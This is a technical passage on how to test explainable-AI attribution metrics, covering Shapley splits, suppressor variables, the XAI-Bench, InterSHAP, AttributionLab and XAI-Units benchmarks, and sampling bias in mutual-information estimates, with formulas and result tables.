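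Owen and Prieur also consider the function 10⁶·x1 + x2, where x1 always equals 10⁶·x2. The first input has by far the larger weight and spread, but the conditional Shapley split is 50/50. They find this reasonable because either input alone determines the output. They contrast this with an earlier extension of variance decomposition to dependent inputs, which can give an input negative importance. An unused input, which scores zero, would then rank above one that the function uses. Shapley shares are never negative because learning one more input never reduces the explained variance.

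Liu and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose. Independent replacement, which they call "true to the model", suits explaining why a model refused a loan. Their example for conditional replacement, which they call "true to the data", is finding the causal features in a drug response. That example seems doubtful, because conditional replacement gives X2 40.5 percent whether or not X2 has any causal effect. Independent replacement is better for testing whether a metric detects what a function uses, and it matches Shekhar's expectation that an unused input should get about 0 percent.

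### An input that cancels noise

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of the blood pressure that is due to age. Age is a suppressor variable here because it is unrelated to the output but helps to predict it by cancelling noise in another input.

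The simplest version has a signal Z and noise N, which are independent and standard normal:

X1 = Z + N, X2 = N, Y = X1 − X2 = Z

X2 has a weight of −1, as large as that of X1 apart from the sign, but Y is independent of X2. On its own, X2 explains none of the variance of Y. X1 explains half of it, and together they explain all of it. The conditional Shapley split is therefore

φ1 = ½·0.5 + ½·(1 − 0) = 0.75

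φ2 = ½·0 + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The 25 percent depends on the signal and the noise having equal variances. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, X2 gets 45 percent.

| Target quantity | X2's share under Y = X1, correlation 0.9 | X2's share under Y = X1 − X2, X2 a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0% | 50% |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, independent replacement | 0% | 41% |
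| Shapley split of variance, independent replacement | 0% | 33% |
| Shapley split of variance, conditional replacement | 40.5% | 25% |
| First-order index, divided by the sum of both | 45% | 0% |
| Unique information | 0% | 0% |

Independent replacement assigns zero to the unused input and credits the suppressor, whereas the first-order index credits only the unused input. Unique information, which Amit and colleagues set out to measure, is zero in both columns. These zeros are not necessarily a merit, because unique information is also zero for X1 under X1 + 10·X2.

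### Should a suppressor score zero?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They reason that people who hear that a brain region was important for a model's prediction of a disease will assume that the region has something to do with the disease. Under this criterion, the answer key for the example above contains only X1, whereas a key based on the weights contains both inputs.

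They tested this on artificial images of two classes. Each image was the sum of a pattern that depended on the class, a distractor pattern that did not, and random noise. A pixel that contains the distractor but not the class pattern plays the role of X2. They trained linear classifiers on the images and checked whether attribution methods highlighted only the class-related pixels. Most methods, including SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, could not distinguish class-related pixels from suppressors.

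Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived attribution scores mathematically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In their two-input problem, Y is +1 or −1, X1 is Y plus noise, and X2 is noise only. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The best linear classifier gives X1 a weight of α and X2 a weight of −α·c·s1/s2, where α scales the weight vector to length 1.

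| Method | Score of the suppressor X2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −α·c·s1/s2 |
| LIME | proportional to the gradient |
| SHAP, independent replacement | −α·c·(s1/s2)·x2 |
| SHAP, conditional replacement | not zero; depends on x1 as well as x2 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling X2) | 2·α²·c²·s1² |
| Pattern (covariance of X2 with the model's output) | 0 |
| FIRM (standard deviation of the expected output given X2) | 0 |
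| M-plot (expected output given X2) | 0 |

Integrated gradients also gives X2 a nonzero score. The paper prints a quadratic formula for this score, but for a linear function the score is the weight times the input's distance from the baseline. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

A Shapley split of the explained variance gives X2 a nonzero score if the analyst fits a new model for each set of inputs. In the equal-variance example, that score is again 25 percent. The split gives X2 zero if the analyst instead reuses the weights of one fitted model and credits each input with its weight times its correlation with the target.

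Haufe and colleagues formalize the requirement as the statistical association property, which says that an input may have a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. In the April 2026 version, they describe this property as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of attribution, such as checking models and making scientific discoveries. They also point out that removal tests cannot show whether a method has the property. Removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a method that gives the suppressor a high score will pass a removal test.

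XOR is a problem for this criterion because neither input alone gives any information about the output, so both would have to score zero, as they do under Pattern, FIRM and the M-plot. One of the purposes Haufe and colleagues list is finding unknown genetic factors that cause disease through a complex interaction, and a method that meets the criterion could miss those factors. Wilming and colleagues leave interacting inputs to future work in their 2023 analysis.

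The other reply is that the model does use X2. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, but they respond that the meaning of "using" an input is unclear. If the noise N rises by 1 in the world, X1 and X2 both rise by 1 and the output of X1 − X2 stays the same. But if a faulty sensor adds 1 to the recorded value of X2 alone, the output falls by 1. The technician who maintains the sensor needs X2 to have a nonzero score, while a doctor looking for causes of the disease needs its score to be zero. Neither score is enough for an auditor who finds a nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model, because the model may be using sex as a predictor or removing its influence from another input.

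Neither answer key is wrong, but a developer has to choose one before running the test. A metric that returns zero for X2 fails under a key based on the function but passes under one based on association with the target.

### How XAI-Bench computes conditional expectations

On real data, conditional replacement requires estimating how the inputs depend on each other, and the estimate may be poor where data are scarce. XAI-Bench avoids this problem because Liu and colleagues choose the distribution. In their main experiments, the features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ.

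Let the subscript A stand for the absent features and P for the present ones. Given the present values x_P, the absent features are again normal, with mean and covariance

μ* = μ_A + Σ_AP·Σ_PP⁻¹·(x_P − μ_P)

Σ* = Σ_AA − Σ_AP·Σ_PP⁻¹·Σ_PA

where each Σ is the block of the covariance matrix for the features named. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, which would mean that knowing some features makes the others less certain.) For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, an absent X1 has a mean of 0.9·x2 and a variance of 0.19. The library draws absent features from this distribution and averages the model's outputs. The distribution is exact, while the average still has some sampling error unless a formula for it exists. Repeating this for every set of present features gives the Shapley values.

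The table shows some results for a neural network trained on a sum of nonlinear functions, with ρ = 0.5. The first column is the correlation between each method's scores and the conditional Shapley values. Faithfulness is the scores' correlation with the change in output when a single feature is absent. Monotonicity is based on the changes in output as features are added in order of their scores.

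| Method | Correlation with Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| L2X (based on mutual information) | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| breakDown (adds the most influential features first) | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Monotonicity barely separates any method from random scores, and breakDown, which comes last in the first column, comes first in the third.

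SHAPR outscores SHAP, as expected, because it uses conditional replacement, like the answer key, while SHAP assumes independent features. For Y = X1 with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, a perfect implementation of SHAP gives the two features contributions of x1 and 0, while the answer key gives them x1 − 0.45·x2 and 0.45·x2. Part of SHAP's shortfall therefore comes from a difference in definition. XAI-Bench also offers an answer key based on independent replacement, and SHAP might well outscore SHAPR on it.

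The same caution applies to the effect of correlation. On a linear rule with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. With ρ = 0.99, LIME's faithfulness was as much as 90 percent lower. But the key also changes with the correlation. When the other features almost determine a feature, leaving it out hardly changes the expected output, however large its weight. A method that outputs the exact weights will then not match the key.

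### The five-rule test with correlated inputs

When the inputs are independent, the values that fit the remaining inputs are simply random draws from the absent input's own distribution. The two kinds of replacement then agree, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove, and Amit and colleagues never had to choose between them. With a correlation of 0.9, the choice would dominate the answer key:

| Fusion rule | X1's share of variance, independent replacement | X1's share of variance, conditional replacement |
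|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 + X2 | 50% | 50% |
| Y = X1·X2 | 50% | 50% |
| Y = X1 + 10·X2 | 0.99% | 42.1% |
| Y = X1 + 100·X2 | 0.010% | 40.7% |
| Y = X2 | 0% | 40.5% |

The last three conditional shares are within two percentage points of each other, so a metric with that target would need a very precise estimator to tell a weight of 10 from a weight of zero.

Correlating the inputs doesn't change the correct values of unique information. At weights 1 and 10, the remaining variance of Y is 100·(1 − ρ²) given X1 and 1 − ρ² given X2. The factor 1 − ρ² cancels in the ratio, so U2 is still ln 10 and U1 is still zero. But the redundancy rises from 0.005 to 0.92 nats. A picture and its caption may contain a lot of redundant information that an estimator could mistake for unique information, while the weighted rules with independent inputs contain almost none.

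### What independent component analysis does to Gaussian inputs

Amit and colleagues apply independent component analysis (ICA) to their inputs. ICA typically first rescales the data so that the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then searches for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible.

For Gaussian inputs, the second step has nothing to find. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables is

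p(x1, x2) = (1/2π)·exp(−(x1² + x2²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by any angle θ gives two new variables,

V1 = cos θ·X1 + sin θ·X2

V2 = −sin θ·X1 + cos θ·X2

that are again independent and standard normal. No angle is better than any other, so the one ICA returns depends on chance patterns in the sample and on where the search starts. With more Gaussian inputs, the same holds for every rotation among them. If at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources, though not their order, sign or scale.

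The rotation is harmless if the developer applies the fusion rule after ICA and computes the metric on the same components. V1 and V2 then replace X1 and X2, and every share derived for independent standard normal inputs still holds. The preprint describes the steps in this order, and the reported zero for X1 under Y = X2 is consistent with that order.

Computing Y from the original inputs but giving the metric the rotated ones would change the correct contributions. The rule Y = X2 becomes Y = sin θ·V1 + cos θ·V2, so V1's share of the variance is sin² θ, which is 25 percent at 30 degrees and 50 percent at 45 degrees. The sum X1 + X2, rotated by 45 degrees, becomes √2·V1, which depends on only one input.

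ICA doesn't fix correlation between real text and image inputs either. When applied to both together, it can return components that each mix text and image. Those components might be independent, but the share assigned to one of them would not be the share of the text or the image alone.

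## From the known rule to a network trained on it

Amit and colleagues intend their metric for neural networks, but they ran it on the outputs of five formulas instead. A developer who wants a more realistic test can replace the formula with a network. They can choose every weight by hand so that the network computes the rule, or train the network on examples until it reproduces the rule's outputs.

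We know how the rule itself or a hand-built network uses its inputs, but all we know about a trained network is that it gives mostly correct outputs on the examples we tried. Suppose the rule is Y = X2, and X1 and X2 happen to be equal in every example. The functions X2, X1 and ½·X1 + ½·X2 then fit the data equally well, and training may produce any of them. X1's true share in these functions is 0, 100 and 50 percent, respectively. A metric that reports 50 percent for X1 may therefore be wrong or may be describing the network correctly.

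### Who is at fault?

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. An explanation should match the model, but the answer key describes the process that generated the data, so a mismatch may be the fault of either the explanation method or the model. He prefers to take the key from a trained model that is simple enough to read. In logistic regression, for example, an input's contribution to the log odds is its weight times its value. Carmichael and Scheirer take the same approach with additive models. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that a method may explain such models well and still fail on the opaque models for which people need it.

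Even a highly accurate network may not use every feature in the known rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. Each had one shape in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and the shapes were rectangles in one image and round in the other. The network classified both images correctly, even when given only the edge shapes. Given only the central shapes, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. An answer key that credited both shapes would have been wrong for this network.

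The same thing happens with datasets much larger than two images. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to recognise shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, a convolutional network reached 86 percent accuracy, and integrated gradients placed 95 percent of its attribution on the object. When some objects appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, accuracy rose to 93 percent and the attribution on the object fell to 53 percent. The network had probably learned to use the background, so the lower attribution may well be correct.

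### InterSHAP on a function and on a network

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, tested their metric on both a function and networks trained on its outputs. The metric, InterSHAP, is the percentage of a system's behaviour that comes from combining modalities. Let v(S) be the probability of the class that the system predicts from the full input, when it receives only the modalities in S. A missing modality is replaced by the same modality from random training cases, and the results are averaged. With two modalities, the interaction is

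∇ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

InterSHAP splits it into two equal terms, φ12 = φ21 = ∇/2. A modality's own contribution is what remains of its Shapley value, φ11 = φ1 − φ12 and φ22 = φ2 − φ21. After averaging each term over all cases,

InterSHAP = (|φ12| + |φ21|) / (|φ11| + |φ22| + |φ12| + |φ21|)

For XOR, ∇ = 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½, so each interaction term is ¼. This equals the Shapley value of 0.25 found earlier, so the modalities contribute nothing on their own and the correct score is 100 percent. The scores don't cancel across cases, because v always refers to the predicted class and so rises from ½ to 1 whether the output is 0 or 1. If modality 1 alone determines the output, v({1}) is already 1, so ∇ is zero and the correct score is 0 percent.

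Wenderoth and colleagues hid the XOR rule in larger inputs. They drew fair bits and turned each bit into a list of normally distributed random numbers, with a mean of −0.35 for a 0 and 0.35 for a 1. They mixed these numbers to get about 100 features per modality. Each dataset has 20,000 samples. In the synergy dataset, each modality contains one of the two bits. In the uniqueness dataset, one modality contains both bits and the other contains only noise. In the redundancy dataset, both modalities contain both bits. The random dataset has random features and labels. The network in the table joins the modalities at its input, and its scores are averages over three training runs.

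| Measure | Uniqueness, function | Uniqueness, network | Synergy, function | Synergy, network | Redundancy, network | Random, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| InterSHAP, computed per case and averaged | 1.8% | 3.4% | 96.9% | 85.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| PID (synergy) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| EMAP (loss of F1) | 0 | 0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
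| SHAPE (cooperation) | 1.6 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

Only the function columns test the metric alone, and InterSHAP is almost exactly right in them. The network's 98.0 percent could also be exactly right, because the network had not learned the rule perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is about 50 for guessing here, was 92.4. A second network shows why it is important to check F1. It processed the modalities separately until just before the output layer, and InterSHAP gave it only 0.5 percent on the synergy data, where the key is 100 percent. A good metric should return a score near zero for this network, because its F1 was 49.7 and it had not learned XOR at all.

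The other three measures also separate synergy from uniqueness on the function, but their values are harder to interpret. The table reports PID in no standard unit, and PID synergy is higher for the random data than for the XOR data. This is very unlikely to be right, because the network's answers on the XOR data depend almost entirely on the combination of modalities, which is already close to the most synergy a yes/no output can have.

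EMAP misses the interactions on the random data, because the network is guessing there and has no performance to lose.

Wenderoth and colleagues attribute SHAPE's odd results to how it replaces missing modalities and calculates base values, but two of those results are close to what its definition implies. SHAPE's cooperation has the same formula as ∇, with F1 as the payoff. Always predicting one of two equally common classes gives an average F1 of 33 (67 for that class and 0 for the other), so XOR should score 100 − 50 − 50 + 33 = 33. On the redundancy data, each modality is nearly sufficient. If each had an F1 of 89 by itself, cooperation would be 97 − 89 − 89 + 33 = −48. The anomalous result is the 16.5 for a network that needs only one modality.

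The redundancy and random datasets have no single correct InterSHAP score because the data don't determine what a network should do. With redundant modalities, a network can use either one or combine them. Networks that joined the modalities at the input and at an intermediate layer both did well, with F1 scores of 97.4 and 92.4, but their InterSHAP scores were 38.6 and 47.2 percent. On the random data, the network's F1 was 50.0, yet it gave its predicted class an average probability of 79.8 percent, so it had learned some pattern from noise. Each of these networks still has a correct InterSHAP score, but we can't calculate it from the dataset without knowing the network's function.

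### Three and four modalities

The network's score on the synergy data fell to 88.8 percent with three modalities and 64.1 percent with four. Wenderoth and colleagues give two reasons. First, they define XOR for several bits as "exactly one bit is 1", so two 1s settle the answer without the remaining bits, and the data contain less synergy. Second, the networks learned the rule less well. The researchers add that they cannot rule out a fault in InterSHAP, which considers only pairs of modalities.

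They report function scores for only two modalities, but the missing scores follow from their formulas. However, the appendix describes the rule in two ways. The algorithm for the baseline function uses "exactly one bit is 1", while the algorithm that generates the data XORs the bits one after another, which gives parity (the output is 1 if the number of 1s is odd). The two rules are the same for two bits.

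| Modalities | Correct score, "exactly one" | Correct score, parity | Trained network | Network's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 94.4 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 79.2 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 66.7% | 64.1% | 76.4 |

(The F1 of 94.4 comes from the paper's discussion; its table of results has 92.4.)

Parity shows most clearly why the correct score falls. With three bits, v is ½ unless all three are present, when it is 1, so no bit contributes anything by itself. Each bit's Shapley value is 1/6. The interaction of a pair is 0 when the third bit is absent and ½ when it is present, which makes each φij 1/8. Each bit belongs to two pairs, so its own contribution is 1/6 − 2/8 = −1/12. InterSHAP takes the absolute value and counts it as single-modality behaviour. The six interaction terms add up to ¾ and the three own contributions to ¼, so the score is 75 percent. This part of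 the fall comes from the metric's definition, so even a perfect network would show it.

If the rule was "exactly one", the four-modality network scores 23 points below the rule's correct score, and either poor learning or an estimation error has to explain the gap. If it was parity, 64.1 percent is about right, but 88.8 percent is 14 points too high. Parity would also rule out the explanation that the data contain less synergy, since under parity an incomplete set of bits carries no information about the output. Running InterSHAP on the function itself with three and four modalities would have separated the metric's errors from the network's.

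### AttributionLab: setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the blame problem by choosing every weight. Their main network takes an image with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and names the patch colour with the most pixels. It consists of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A few of these can recognise a whole number N:

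G_N(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − N) − ReLU(x − N − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

G_N is 1 if x is greater than N and 0 otherwise. I_N is 1 only if x equals N, so for N = 5 the inputs 4, 5 and 6 give 0, 1 and 0. Three such detectors, I_R, I_G and I_B, check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2) is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax converts the counts into probabilities.

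The answer key gives +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other patch colours and 0 to the background. A method passes if its F1 against this key is at least 0.5.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | If the sign is ignored | On positive or negative pixels separately |
| LIME (scores whole image segments) | With segments from SAM or Quickshift | With segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
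| Integrated gradients, Occlusion | With the true background (20, 20, 20) as baseline | With black (0, 0, 0) as baseline |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb (smooth heat maps) | On positive pixels | Cannot show negative pixels |

The equal scores of −1 in the answer key are a convention. After the softmax, a pixel's effect on the winner's probability depends on how close its colour is to winning. If a colour is five pixels behind the runner-up, each of its pixels has only about 0.7 percent (e⁻⁵) of the effect of a runner-up pixel. A method that measured these effects perfectly would therefore not get a full score against the answer key.

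### Inputs outside the design

Whether integrated gradients passes depends on the choice between black and very dark grey because Zhang and colleagues gave their network a second mode of behaviour. Any colour that is neither a patch colour nor the exact background switches on extra channels, which feed into the counting layers through random connections. Black is such a colour, so replacing a pixel with black switches on these channels as well as removing the pixel. This design imitates a trained network, whose output can be unpredictable for inputs unlike its training data. In a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels and whose true background is black, integrated gradients with a black baseline was nearly perfect.

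The same problem affects tests that don't use an answer key. Insertion and Deletion add or remove pixels in order of their scores and track the output, and Sensitivity-N compares the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each test and correlated each ranking with the one from their answer key, so a correlation of 1 means the same order. The correlations they report don't match the rankings they print, so the table also shows correlations recalculated from those rankings.

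| Test | Reported, with the unseen-input effect | Reported, without | Recalculated, with | Recalculated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both versions support the conclusion that unfamiliar inputs make these tests less reliable. The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because there are only eight methods and partly because the answer key also changed, from all relevant pixels in the rankings without the effect to only positive pixels in the rankings with it.

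InterSHAP also has to replace the inputs it removes. This is harmless on the XOR data because every combination of bits occurs naturally, but in real data some combinations may never occur. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) replaces a missing tissue image or gene profile with the dataset's average embedding, which may not resemble any patient's. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with randomly shuffled and zero embeddings, and reports that the results are robust.

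### XAI-Units: one behaviour at a time

Lee and colleagues create unit tests for attribution methods by pairing each synthetic tabular dataset with a hand-built network that has one specific behaviour. They also train an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on each dataset. The table shows the mean squared error against the answer key, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

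| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.045 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
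| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME, linear | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.076 |

Nearly every method is exact on the hand-built weighted sum. The small errors on the trained network come at least partly from the network itself, which had not learned the rule perfectly.

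In the interaction test, the weight of a continuous input x depends on a second input c, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, so the output is 3 when x and c are both 1. The answer key first sets c to 1, which changes nothing while x is zero, and then sets x to 1, which raises the output by 3. It therefore assigns 3 to x and 0 to c. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns 2 to x and 1 to c. Its error comes from this difference in definition, so better sampling would not remove it.

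In the conflict test, c = 1 cancels the effect of x. If cancelling means that the weight drops to zero, this is the interaction rule with different numbers, except that the answer key here introduces x before c. For an x that would contribute 3, the key assigns 3 to x and −3 to c. The three gradient-based methods assign zero to both inputs because the cancelled neuron has a zero gradient. This is wrong under the conflict test's key but would be right under the interaction test's key.

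The 3 and −3 are useful because two zeros would hide how one input changes the effect of another. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Still, the benchmark partly measures whether a method introduces inputs in the same order as the benchmark's developers did.

The clearest success was finding a discrepancy between the original DeepLIFT paper and the method's implementation in the widely used Captum library. In one hand-built classifier, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get zero attribution. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on these inputs. The original paper recommends explaining the raw class scores and then normalising the result, but Captum normalised only when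 it explained the probabilities. Following the paper's procedure reduced the error to zero. On the trained network, Captum's default version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the discrepancy.

### Are hand-built networks too artificial?

The main objection to such tests is that nobody uses hand-built networks, and methods may behave differently on trained ones. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. The difference seems to matter, since the gradient-based methods did better on trained networks in the conflict test. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because training spreads the conflict over many neurons.

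A hand-built network can also affect a method's score in ways the rule doesn't. In the interaction example, integrated gradients would assign 2 to x and 1 to c if applied to the smooth formula x·(1 + 2c). It matched the key of 3 and 0 only because of how the hand-built network behaves for values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the test only needs to find counterexamples. If developers claim that a method works on every network of some class, one failure within the class refutes the claim, while a pass proves little. This argument is convincing as long as the hand-built network belongs to the class. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about the size of a small trained image network, but size is not the only similarity that matters. Lee and colleagues add that only a synthetic model is guaranteed to follow the intended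 rule, and they provide trained networks for comparison.

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have tried to build transformers, the type of network behind these models, that follow a known program. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs directly into a transformer's weights, but acknowledges that the result is not very realistic. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains transformers to follow a known program internally. During training, the procedure swaps internal values between inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would in the program. This gives more realistic weights and a known mechanism, but the training often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

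## Sampling error, binning and scores expressed as percentages

A metric can disagree with the answer key even when it is tested on the rule itself, either because it measures a different quantity from the one in the key or because it measures the right quantity inaccurately. Under Y = X1 + 10·X2, a metric based on weights gives X1 a share of 9.1 percent however much data it receives. It will not match a key based on variance, which gives X1 0.99 percent. An estimator of variance shares that returns 3 percent from a small sample may only need more data.

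Developers can tell these errors apart by changing one thing at a time. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and it disappears if they replace the sample with the exact probabilities under the rule. A metric that sorts its data into bins still has a binning error, which shrinks as the bins get narrower. Any error that remains after both changes comes from the definition or from a bug. Developers may then be able to identify what the metric computes by comparing its scores with the formulas for other target quantities.

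### Mutual information from bins

The simplest estimator of mutual information counts the samples in each combination of bins and puts the observed frequencies into the formula. Suppose X1 and Y are independent, each has ten equally likely bins, and there are 1,000 samples. Each of the 100 combinations would contain 10 samples on average, but by chance some contain 6 and others 14. These differences raise the estimate just as real dependence would. The true value here is zero and the estimate can't be negative, so chance can only make it too high.

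The size of this bias follows from a standard result in statistics. If the variables are independent, 2N times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (kx − 1)(ky − 1) degrees of freedom, where N is the number of samples and kx and ky are the numbers of bins. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

bias ≈ (kx − 1)(ky − 1)/(2N) nats

Amit and colleagues don't report their sample size. With 1,000 samples, for example, Shekhar's cube-root rule gives ten bins, and the bias is 81/2,000, or about 0.04 nats. Under X1 + 10·X2, the true information in X1 is 0.005 nats, about an eighth of the bias. The estimate also varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.006 nats, so a single run can't reliably distinguish a weight ratio of 1:10 from 1:100, or from a rule that doesn't use X1.

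A developer can't tell from the number alone that an estimate of 0.04 nats is noise, because a real correlation of 0.28 between X1 and Y would produce the same value. If they took the estimate at face value, they would conclude that X2 has about three times the weight of X1, when it has ten times.

More data helps very slowly under the cube-root rule, because the number of bins grows with the sample:

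| Samples | Bins per variable | Bias | Bias relative to X1's true 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | 0.064 nats | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.041 nats | 8 times |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.023 nats | 5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.005 nats | equal |

Binning also causes an error in the other direction, because it discards information. X2 has 2.31 nats of information about Y under this rule, but ten K-means bins per variable preserve only about 1.6. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good result at one sample size and one number of bins may be luck.

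In the five-rule test, this bias can explain an X1 bar of at most about 3 percent, because the estimate of U1 can't exceed the estimate of I(X1; Y), which averages about 0.046 nats, compared with 1.6 nats for X2. On a chart, that would be a thin bar that a reader could easily mistake for a small real contribution. A bar of 9 percent would need another cause. If the inputs were vectors, as Shekhar describes them, clustering is a good candidate. A round Gaussian cloud has no natural clusters, so K-means may divide X2 and Y differently and lose most of X2's information.

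The rule Y = X2 can't reveal the bias. If X2 and Y have the same bins, X2's bin determines Y's bin, so X1 adds no information. The estimate of U1 is therefore exactly zero in every sample, and any chance association between X1 and Y counts as redundancy. Adding some noise to Y would make the rule a useful test of how the metric handles an unused input.

### Synergy and the cube-root rule

The bias is much larger for synergy. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) studied it in simulations and brain recordings in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*. Let S be the number of bins for the output and R the number for each input. The bias in the information from one input grows as S·R/N, but the bias for both inputs together grows as S·R²/N, because that estimate requires the frequency of every triple of bins. Most of the extra bias appears in the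 synergy estimate.

Under the cube-root rule, S·R² equals N, so there are always as many triples as samples. For independent variables with equally likely bins, the estimate of the joint information then approaches 0.57 nats (0.83 bits) as the sample grows, although the true value is zero. Amit and colleagues report between 0.25 and 0.48 bits of synergy across the layers of SmolVLM, a small vision-language model. The bias is smaller when the inputs carry more information about the output, so some of this synergy may be real, but we can't tell how much if Amit and colleagues used the cube-root rule.

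Lorenz and colleagues describe two ways to correct the bias. One is to repeat the estimate on half and a quarter of the data and extrapolate to an infinite sample. In the example above, the estimate for X1 is about 0.046 nats with 1,000 samples and about 0.086 with 500 samples and the same ten bins. Halving the sample doubled the bias, so the increase of 0.04 nats equals the bias in the full sample. Subtracting it leaves the correct 0.005 (before rounding, 0.0455 − 0.0405). This works only if the number of bins stays fixed.

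The other way to correct the bias is to shuffle the outputs among the cases, which destroys any real relationship, and subtract the information estimated from the shuffled data. For synergy this usually subtracts slightly too much, because the bias is larger for shuffled data than for informative data. Extrapolation tends to subtract too little, so Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two corrections.

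Both corrections worked well when N was greater than 4·S·R². The cube-root rule misses this condition by a factor of four at every sample size. To meet it with 1,000 samples, a developer could use at most six bins per variable. Amit and colleagues' published algorithm calculates the four parts directly from the observed frequencies, without a correction.

The bias can reverse a conclusion. For 6,209 pairs of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, with about 140 trials per session, the uncorrected estimates showed more synergy than redundancy, but all the corrected estimates showed more redundancy than synergy. Another dataset included human brain activity from before a stimulus appeared, which serves as a natural control because it can't contain information about the stimulus. The uncorrected estimates still showed information and synergy in that activity, and the corrections removed both.

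### Gaussian estimators

Developers can avoid bins by assuming that all variables are Gaussian and calculating the information from their covariances. With one number per variable, the bias in mutual information falls to about 1/(2N), which is 0.0005 nats for 1,000 samples, or a tenth of X1's true value under X1 + 10·X2. But the assumption causes an error that more data cannot remove. Under Y = X1·X2, each input has zero covariance with the output, so a Gaussian estimator gives an estimate of zero information for each input alone.

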